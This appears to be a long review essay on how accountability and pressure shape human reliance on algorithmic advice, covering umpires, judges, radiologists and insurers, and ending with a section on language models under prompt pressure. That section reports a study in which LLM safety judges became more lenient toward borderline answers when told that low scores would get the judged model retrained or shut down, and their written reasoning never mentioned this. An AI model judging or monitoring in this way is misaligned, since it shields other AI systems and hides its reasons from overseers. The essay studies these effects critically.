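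Accountability had less effect on professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights, making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots may already feel so accountable for their flying that a researcher can add little. Those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

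Telling people that they are responsible may also do little to make them check an AI system's recommendations. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some participants read that the system could make errors, others read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest received only general information. The warning about errors made people check the recommendations more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more chose more suitable applicants.

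One possible reason, based on the effort model, is that the value of a check depends on both how bad an uncaught error would be and how likely the person thinks an error is. Suppose a check takes effort worth 6 cents and always reveals an error, and that the blame for an uncaught error feels as bad as losing $2. A check is then worth only 2 cents to someone who thinks the AI is wrong in 1 case out of 100, so they skip it. Doubling the blame raises the value to 4 cents, which is still less than the effort. For someone who thinks the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, a check is worth 20 cents even at the original level of blame, so they check.

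But people sometimes follow wrong advice even when they know that an aid makes errors. The students in Skitka's flight task thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Accountability may work best on people who also expect errors, but Kupfer and colleagues had no group that received both messages. A registered trial of demand forecasting, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, could help settle this, because it varies people's trust in an AI tool separately from their accountability for its errors. It began in October 2025 and runs until December 2027.

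### Sharing the blame with an adviser

Accountability can also affect whose advice people want, because an adviser who shares the blame for a bad decision is useful even if the advice is poor.

In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023) asked 806 people to imagine making a medical or financial decision as part of a board or committee. Participants rated how responsible a human and an algorithmic adviser would be, and then chose between them. They saw the human as more responsible, and this perception made them more likely to choose the human. Some participants also read a disclaimer that the adviser bore no responsibility. The disclaimer lowered the perceived responsibility of the human adviser but not that of the algorithm, presumably because people had not expected to share much blame with an algorithm.

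In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all of whom had a budget and at least one subordinate. The managers had to decide how many walking aids a fictional company should make. Each saw a sales forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system, and could adjust it. The forecast was the same in both cases, and the researchers had made it a bad one, so managers who wanted to be accurate had reason to change it.

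Managers whose final forecast was off by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters, about two sentences. In some groups, managers who did not change the adviser's forecast were exempt, however wrong it was.

| Adviser | Average adjustment, no exemption | Average adjustment, exemption | Forecast error, no exemption | Forecast error, exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.1% | 2.8% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
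| AI system | 5.2% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 17.0% |

The exemption roughly halved the adjustments to the human expert's forecast, which suggests that some managers accepted a forecast they would otherwise have corrected. It had no such effect on adjustments to the AI's forecast. Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers doubt their superiors would accept an AI system as a scapegoat.

That explanation doesn't fully fit the experiment, because the rules excused managers in the same way whichever adviser they had. Perhaps the managers answered as they would have at work, where no such rule exists. The evidence is also weak. The difference between the two advisers narrowly missed statistical significance, and so did the increase in forecast error with the human expert. The researchers excluded 82 of the original 225 managers for failing comprehension questions, which left between 23 and 44 in each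 group.

If the result holds, AI advice gives people less protection from blame than human advice does, so they have less reason to follow bad AI recommendations just to protect themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also supports this. In four experiments with 1,801 people, participants assigned more responsibility to a person who worked with an AI system than to one who worked with a colleague. In one of the experiments, participants imagined assessing loan applications with an AI system or a colleague, then rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome.

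However, the difference in how much responsibility people assign to human and AI advisers can be very small. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined how people judge someone who has followed advice to behave generously or selfishly. On a scale where higher scores put more of the responsibility on the adviser, human advisers scored about 37.5 and AI advisers about 35, so decision-makers kept slightly more of the responsibility after taking advice from an AI.

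Neither of these studies measured whether people who expect more of the blame check AI advice more carefully or simply avoid it.

### When a mistake would be grave

Filiz, Judek and colleagues found in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* that people were less likely to choose the more accurate adviser when the consequences were grave, even though they had more reason to. In 2020, 143 German students each took the role of a businessperson and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide a service. They knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the humans 60%, and they received €4 if the service succeeded.

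Only the service differed between groups. Three services could do serious harm (driving, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files), and the other three could not (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). The algorithm was always the better choice, but 49% of students chose the humans for the potentially harmful services, compared with 29% for the others.

These services differ in more than gravity. Students may have thought that judging a criminal case requires moral understanding, or doubted that self-driving cars were ready. They also rated the gravity of choosing recipes, which was classed as a minor service, at 7.9 out of 10.

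Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) therefore changed only the consequences in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*. They asked 150 students to choose between a management consultant and a computer program to advise a company on a complex decision. The success rates were again 60% and 70%, and success paid €1. Half of the students read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that a failure could destroy the company. In the first group, 17% chose the consultant, compared with 31% in the second.

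The effect was in the same direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Filiz and colleagues emphasise the 99 business students, among whom the share rose from 12% to 36%. By subtraction, it must have fallen among the other 51 students, from 30% (7 of 23) to 21% (6 of 28). Business students may take a threat to a company more seriously, but with groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

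The known success rates make it possible to calculate what these choices cost.

| Experiment | Chose the algorithm, minor consequences | Chose the algorithm, grave consequences | Expected success, minor consequences | Expected success, grave consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six services | 70.8% | 50.7% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Advice to a company | 82.7% | 69.3% | 68.3% | 66.9% |

Graver consequences therefore led to between one and two more failures per 100 decisions. The increase was small because the algorithm was only 10 percentage points more accurate than the humans. If the algorithm had been right 95% of the time and the humans 60%, the shift in the first experiment would have caused about seven more failures per 100 decisions, all in cases where failure did the most harm.

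Other research suggests that people turn to human advisers when more is at stake. Pearson (2016) had 126 people choose the safest route for a simulated military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Trust in the human rose with perceived risk, while trust in the automated tool fell as the workload increased. The American Marketing Association's summary of a meta-analysis, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, reports that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, and are more open to AI advice when the stakes are low.

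Grave consequences and performance pay are different kinds of pressure, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the Vienna price experiment, in which performance pay made people rely more on an algorithm that was better than they were. In the first experiment by Filiz and colleagues, success paid €4 whether the service was reading scans or choosing recipes, so students had no extra financial reason to choose the algorithm when the consequences were graver. Choosing the human experts cost them only 40 cents on average, so students who believed that people should make such decisions could act on that belief at little cost.

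The alternatives also differed. The Vienna participants weighed the algorithm's estimate against their own guess, while the students chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Someone who oversees an AI system usually has no second adviser, so a preference for human experts in grave cases doesn't show whether an overseer would catch more of the AI's errors in those cases.

### Imagined and felt pressure

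These scenarios, like others described as high-stakes, put no real patient or company at risk, so participants may not have felt the worry that can cause choking. The only real consequence in the managers' experiment was having to write two sentences.

In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf created real pressure before participants received advice by using the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges. They also varied whether participants had a financial incentive. Participants then learned a pattern with advice from two AI partners that alternated every ten rounds, one more reliable than the other.

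Stress and money both affected how people relied on the more reliable partner, and money had the stronger effect. Neither made much difference with the less reliable one. People took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to accept it, and the slowest decisions came from stressed participants who had money at stake. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret the delay as a sign of more deliberate thought. Stress could also slow people by distracting them, in which case the extra time would not improve their decisions.

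### What workers say about checking

Surveys ask people about work with real consequences. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with AI and reported thinking critically in about 60% of them. Critical thinking included setting a clear goal and refining the request, as well as checking the output.

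Workers said they thought critically to improve the quality of their work and to avoid harmful mistakes. Lack of time was one of the obstacles. One salesperson, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the results. The pressure to meet the quota made mistakes matter more and left less time to catch them. In the effort model, these two effects oppose each other, but the survey can't show which is usually stronger because it did not follow the same workers as their stakes or deadlines changed.

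Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The first finding fits the argument that people check only if they expect to find errors. But both findings are correlations, and people may trust AI most on routine tasks that need little thought anyway.

Self-reports are also a poor measure of how well people check. Someone who skims an AI-written summary and finds nothing wrong may sincerely report having checked it. Workers can't report errors they never noticed, and some may be reluctant to admit that they passed on AI output unread. The flight task avoided these problems because the researchers planted errors and counted how many of them people caught. An employer could do the same with a sample of routine and important cases to learn whether high stakes lead to better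 checking at work.

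## Evidence from sport, courts, clinics and offices

In professional tennis, cameras record where the ball landed, so researchers can count the errors that experienced officials make while doing their normal job in front of a crowd. Few other employers know afterwards which of their staff's decisions were wrong.

Evidence of this quality is rare in other workplaces. The stakes there are real and the people deciding are professionals, but nobody assigns judges or doctors to high or low pressure at random, so researchers have to find a date or rule that changed the pressure on some decisions but not others. They also often can't tell whether a decision was right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

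### Umpires and the cameras

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, studied tennis umpires after their calls became open to public correction by a machine, the reverse of human oversight of AI. In 2006, top men's tournaments began to let players challenge calls. After a challenge, a stadium screen showed the ball's path as calculated by Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm. Calls that Hawk-Eye contradicted were overturned.

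Some tournaments ran the cameras before they allowed challenges, so umpires' errors can be compared with and without challenges. The data cover about 474,000 bounces from seven tournaments without challenges and 28 with them. For balls within 10 cm of the line, umpires' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, or about 8% lower, once players could challenge. Almog and colleagues presented this as an improvement in the 2024 version of their paper, but in a later revision they treat it as a difference that could be due to chance. Either way, there is no sign that umpires relaxed because the cameras would catch their mistakes.

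The kind of error changed more clearly. Umpires called 42.8% of balls landing within 2 cm of the line on either side in before challenges were introduced, and 49.0% afterwards. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls up to 2 cm out, and fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 2 cm in. In the 2024 version, errors rose overall on serves this close to the line.

Umpires had a reason to prefer wrong "in" calls to wrong "out" calls. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that the players can't resume. The umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it, often while the players and the crowd protest. Correcting a wrong "in" call is simpler, because the point should already have ended.

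The 2024 version also estimates how unpleasant umpires found being corrected. In its model, a right call is worth 1 to the umpire, an uncorrected wrong call is worth 0, and attention takes effort. It uses the calls made without challenges to estimate how much effort accuracy takes, then works out how unpleasant a correction must be to explain the later calls. For the closest balls, a corrected "out" call is worth about −1 and a corrected "in" call about 0.9, almost as much as a right call.

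Almog and colleagues summarise this as umpires caring twice as much about wrong "out" calls as before. That applies only to the calls that players challenged, which were 43% of wrong "out" calls and 41% of wrong "in" calls, according to the 2024 version. Averaged over all wrong calls, whether or not players challenged them, the loss from a wrong "out" call rose from 1 to about 1.4, and the loss from a wrong "in" call fell from 1 to about 0.6.

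These numbers measure embarrassment only indirectly. The model assumes that any change in the calls not explained by attention comes from the unpleasantness of correction, but some of it could come from a new habit spreading among umpires. The revised version omits the estimate. It also counts far fewer corrections of wrong "out" calls, 22% of those within 10 cm of the line, so the old figures would need recalculating anyway.

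The revised version instead looks at what happened within matches. After a correction, umpires' later calls shifted away from the error they had just made, and the shift was 8.9 points larger per correction after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call. A correction also shifted later calls more than a failed challenge did, which suggests that being wrong in public mattered, not just being checked. Fear of correction alone would not explain the drift towards "in", and the awkward aftermath of a wrong "out" call is a better explanation. Challenges overturned 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so an umpire who only wanted to avoid correction should have called more balls out.

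The main doubt is that nearly all the tournaments without challenges came earlier and were a different mix of events. The main result is a 14.5-point contrast between the rise in errors just outside the line and the fall just inside it. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appear in both periods, the contrast shrank to 10.2 points and could be due to chance. However, a leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

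### Bail judges and recommendations

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that when a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay bail to go free, a lenient decision looks wrong if the defendant then commits a crime or misses the trial, but a harsh one never looks wrong. In 2018, a defendant in Kentucky spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay $7,500, and nobody can check whether jailing him was a mistake.

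Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examines whether an algorithm's recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for an error. Kentucky suits this question because judges there could already hear an algorithm's prediction before the state introduced recommendations. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and a court officer could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Judges could override it by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

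The recommendation followed directly from the risk level, so it added no information. Even so, across about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. This suggests that recommendations affect decisions through more than the information they carry.

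Albright also makes a narrower comparison, between defendants with 13 points, the top of the moderate range, and those with 14, the bottom of the high range. Before the law, defendants with 13 points were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is the estimated effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate for defendants with 14 points. This estimate is slightly too high because the law also required judges to consider risk levels, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases and puts the true effect at 30–40%.

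The proposed explanation is that the legislature took over some of the blame. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory covers the opposite case, in which judges suffer for defying a recommendation to jail. In the earlier example, the judge released anyone with a risk of up to 20%. If a recommendation to release lowers the harm the judge assigns to a wrongful release from 4 to 3, the limit rises to 25% (1 ÷ (1 + 3)).

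However, the Kentucky data do not measure blame. Judges may have followed the law because they thought a legislature's wishes deserved respect, or because accepting a default is easy on a phone call of a few minutes. Albright's wording has become more careful. The April 2025 version suggests that recommendations influence judges by "reducing their liability", while Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

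Some anecdotal evidence suggests that blame plays a role. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

The change in judges' decisions affected pretrial release less than one might expect. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of Kentucky's low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, whereas it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Before the law, far more defendants were released than were spared money bail, so many must have been paying it. For them, the new leniency saved money rather than time in jail.

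### Judges before an election

Kentucky's judges got a new recommendation while the pressure on them stayed much the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) instead studies a change in pressure, the approach of a competitive election. The data cover 38,953 bail cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017, according to an appendix. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of the cases, and judges released two-thirds of those defendants.

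Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The other judges serve as the comparison group, and because election dates are fixed by the calendar, it is hard to think of another cause that would come and go at the same time. This is probably the best field evidence that fear of blame changes how experts respond to an algorithm.

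But it does not show that the judges relied more on the algorithm, because a judge who became harsher before an election would also agree with more recommendations to detain. The sample of 17 judges in one election year is also small.

Misconduct before trial hardly changed despite the extra detentions. Detaining more people should reduce misconduct almost automatically, because someone in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside. The additional detainees therefore either posed little risk or were too few to affect the total. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

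One could defend the judges by arguing that following the algorithm is usually wise. The same three researchers found in another study, which NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises, that about 90% of judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. (Part of that comparison is an estimate, because nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done.)

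The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the unrelated case of someone who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, while the better judges showed no such drop. A visible failure seems to have frightened the judges who already made poorer use of their discretion.

### Radiologists

The clearest experiment on whether radiologists catch an AI system's errors, by Dratsch and colleagues, had discouraging results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

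| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group answered correctly less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether radiologists are more careful with real patients.

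In real-world breast screening in Germany, radiologists spent less time on examinations that an AI system had tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the system tagged 56.7% of examinations this way. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on these, 30 seconds on examinations without a tag and 99 seconds on those that triggered a safety-net alert from the AI.

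Normal examinations are probably easier to read, so a reading time of sixteen seconds isn't necessarily a sign of overreliance. The researchers calculated that if nobody had looked at the examinations tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI. By that estimate, hurrying through these images does little harm. However, the study could not time the group without AI, so nobody knows how quickly radiologists would have read the same easy images on their own. A detection rate also leaves out every cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

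Radiologists took significantly longer when they had AI predictions and did no better on average, according to Almog and colleagues' summary of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). A tag that sorts routine cases probably saves more work than a prediction that the radiologist has to weigh against other evidence.

A Swedish experiment gives reason to doubt that detection rates measured in studies hold in clinics. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers flagged, fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy cases they left unflagged, rose by 28%. But even without AI, the readers caught many more of the cancers and raised far more false alarms than the doctors who had originally assessed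 the examinations for the screening programme. People reading a set they expect to be full of cancers, with no follow-up appointments to arrange, may flag what they would pass over in a busy clinic. Laboratory estimates of how often radiologists catch an AI's errors could therefore be too high.

Fewer studies have examined workload directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, a national survey in China, found that radiologists who used AI were more likely to report burnout, especially if they also had a high workload. The survey does not establish that AI caused the burnout, which may have come first, since overstretched departments have the most reason to buy AI. It also did not compare the accuracy of tired and rested radiologists.

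### How jurors judge an override

Doctors who use AI also have to think about being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after delayed treatment. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read different accounts of what an AI system had found and how often it was wrong.

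Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* found that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a problem when the AI had missed it too than when the AI had found it. The researchers warn that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rate.

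It makes sense that the error rate matters, because a trial gives jurors a misleading sample. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 60 alerts from an AI system, 59 of which are false alarms, and the one correct alert leads to a lawsuit. The jurors see only the correct alert that the radiologist dismissed. Unless someone tells them about the other 59, they can't know that dismissing an alert was usually right.

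The radiologist's workflow also affects how jurors judge liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, used a case in which the AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). This result doesn't show whether a second read would prevent such errors.

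Mock jurors read a summary and do not deliberate for days or hear rival experts. Many countries do not use jurors for these cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that people usually expect malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI advice, whereas the American experiments suggest it discourages them from rejecting it. In some legal systems, court-appointed experts decide liability and might not react as jurors do, so the researchers ran a randomised trial across countries.

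Legal worries can affect patients only if doctors feel them while they work, and some do. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and found that 32% worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Only 6% admitted to looking less carefully after it had found nothing. The worry may also fade. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a British evaluation of software for chest X-rays, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. I expect the fear to matter most where the software is new or a colleague has just been sued, but nobody seems to have linked radiologists' legal worries to their diagnoses.

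### Insurance staff and the algorithm's numbers

Judges and radiologists face mostly indirect pressure to agree with an algorithm, but an employer can also make agreement a target. UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, allegedly did this with nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The pressure on staff with an unusual patient would depend heavily on whether the goal applied to each patient or to the average over many. A goal for each patient would have left staff almost no room to use their own judgment, while under an average they could still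 have kept one person longer and sent another home earlier.

Former patients and their heirs are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used the nH Predict tool to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). A spokesperson for Optum, part of the same group, rejected this, telling Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that staff do not use it to decide coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

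The court has let the suit continue, which does not mean it has found the allegations true. In May 2026, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a class of patients. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

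In a second case, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna had a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. The doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim.

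Cigna calls the report "misleading and inflammatory". It says that the process, known as PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), covers only a small subset of services and does not deny patients care, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports. In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". If the process only checks whether a procedure is on a list for a given diagnosis, a doctor may have little to add, and the average time alone cannot show that any particular refusal was wrong. But the average time makes it hard to believe that a doctor weighed each patient's circumstances.

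That difference matters legally. In 2025 a federal judge in California let parts of the case go ahead, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The parties were still gathering evidence when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on 24 August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were due to testify for this suit and a similar one in Connecticut at the same time.

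Neither case has a comparison group like the judges who were not up for re-election, so even a win for the plaintiffs would not show how much a target or a fast process changed the decisions. Better evidence would include how often staff departed from nH Predict before and after any target was introduced, and how many of Cigna's refusals a doctor would have reversed after opening the file. The companies' own records are the most likely source.

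## How AI systems decide under pressure

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces text by continuing the text it receives, which researchers call the prompt. Pressure on a model can come from words in the prompt about rewards, threats, deadlines or targets, from a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers, or from a user who keeps insisting. None of this requires the model to feel anything. For example, promising a tip in the prompt could change the answer even though nobody pays it, because models learn from text that people wrote, and people often respond to money and urgency.

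Rewards affect a model more directly during training, when developers score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the experiments below changed only the prompt, not the model.

Capping the amount of reasoning a model may write before it answers, or switching that reasoning off, reduces the computing it can use. Telling it to hurry because customers are waiting adds pressure without taking away any computing.

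### Tips, threats and encouragement

The claim that pressure improves a model's answers dates back to *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which tested sentences such as "This is very important to my career" and claimed a relative improvement of 115%. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) traced the size of that figure to picking the best-performing of 11 sentences. The average improvement over all 11 in the original results was 2.58% across the benchmarks. When the experiment was repeated, the improvement was 1%, which could be due to chance.

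Picking the best of 11 sentences makes even a useless one look good. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right whichever sentence is used, and each sentence is tested on its own random set of 100 questions. The best of the 11 would score about 68% on average through luck alone.

*StressPrompt* (2024) reported that small models performed best under moderate stress, the same inverted-U pattern that textbooks describe for people. One of its main examples is weak evidence for this. Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics test rose from 0.04 at stress level 1 to 2.93 at level 6. If these are percentages, the model got almost everything wrong at both levels, and the prompt may only have changed whether the model formatted its answers so the grader could read them.

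The idea of tipping a chatbot came from a social media post. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested it with promised tips of $1 to $1,000, but on models that are now long out of date. A much better test is *Artificial Effort*, by Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), which gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. One prompt promised $0.50 per right answer, and another said there was no bonus. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it. When the prompt also told the model it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% either way.

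The models also showed no sign of choking. One task was to find the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10, much like the task on which MIT students did worse when offered a large reward. For individual models and tasks, the promise mostly changed accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Models that reason before they answer can write more or less, so Belotti and colleagues go too far in arguing that models have no effort to adjust because each request triggers a fixed computation. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a prompt demanding maximum effort made such models write 10–15% more, with accuracy about the same or slightly better. The students in Nairobi likewise spent longer on each question for a large bonus without getting many more right. The promise in *Artificial Effort* also could do little to increase effort, because the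 researchers had already set adjustable models to high effort and capped every answer, including the reasoning, at 2,048 tokens (pieces of words).

Money may be the wrong thing to offer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead offered seven models outcomes that models rank highly when asked to choose, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. The models were promised these outcomes in return for a successful essay, translation or other piece of writing, but the promises did not work as incentives.

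It is easier to make a model's work worse through prompt wording than to make it better. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of wording on five older models, including GPT-4o, in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. Encouragement, such as a promised $1,000 reward, and threats had mixed effects on the quality of the work. But prompts that described the task as meaningless or too difficult reliably made answers shorter and worse. The prompt about difficulty ended by saying there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less.

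A prompt's wording changes a model's style more readily than its ability. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics problems and offered praise for either caution or confident, short answers. The model hedged in 13–17% of its answers when offered praise for caution and in 4% when offered praise for confidence. Accuracy was identical at the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, it was 79% with praise for caution and 67% with praise for confidence, a difference of three answers out of 24.

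Averages can hide effects on particular questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes helped a model answer a question and sometimes hurt, and that it was hard to predict which. So if offering a model a tip or threatening it seems to improve one answer, that is little evidence that it will improve the next.

### Stakes for an AI judge

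Developers often use one language model to judge whether another's answers are safe. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 answers under four prompts. One prompt was neutral. Each of the other three added a sentence giving a different consequence: low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

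The judges became more lenient, mainly on borderline answers. On one safety test, all three judges called a smaller share of borderline answers unsafe under each of the three sentences, with drops of 2 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came when high scores would lead to release, even though a risk to millions of users is a reason to be stricter.

Gupta and colleagues count 58 of their 72 comparisons as lenient, but this exaggerates the pattern because the 58 include comparisons with no change. The consistent fall on borderline answers is more convincing. It also resembles the pattern among tennis umpires, whose calls shifted most on balls close to the line. When a verdict depends on the judge's threshold, the stakes can change the verdict without affecting the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

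Reading the judge's reasoning would not have revealed the problem. One of the three models wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A scoring rule specifies exactly how many points a model gains or loses for each response. In one example from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer gains 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85, and abstaining gains nothing. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 85%, according to the formula used for the film questions, loss ÷ (gain + loss).

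Many models respond little to a stated penalty for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost all questions even when the stated penalty was high enough that they should have declined most of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

Even a model that abstains may not be following the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and abstaining earned a fraction of a point equal to the threshold, such as 0.75 for a threshold of 75%. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

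| Change to the prompt | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Adding the "I abstain" line, at a threshold of 75% | Rose from 20% to 91% |
| Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, with the line | Fell by 0.8 points |
| Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, without the line | Fell by 5.5 points |

The models abstained as often when caution was a mistake as when it was appropriate, so the first row alone makes them look more properly cautious than they were. When they had to answer every question, the models were right 35% to 61% of the time. At a threshold of 50%, the most accurate model would have earned 0.61 points per question by answering everything and 0.50 by always abstaining.

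One explanation is that models lack an accurate estimate of how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by stating in the prompt the probability that a given answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means the model follows the rule exactly, the models scored 0.037.

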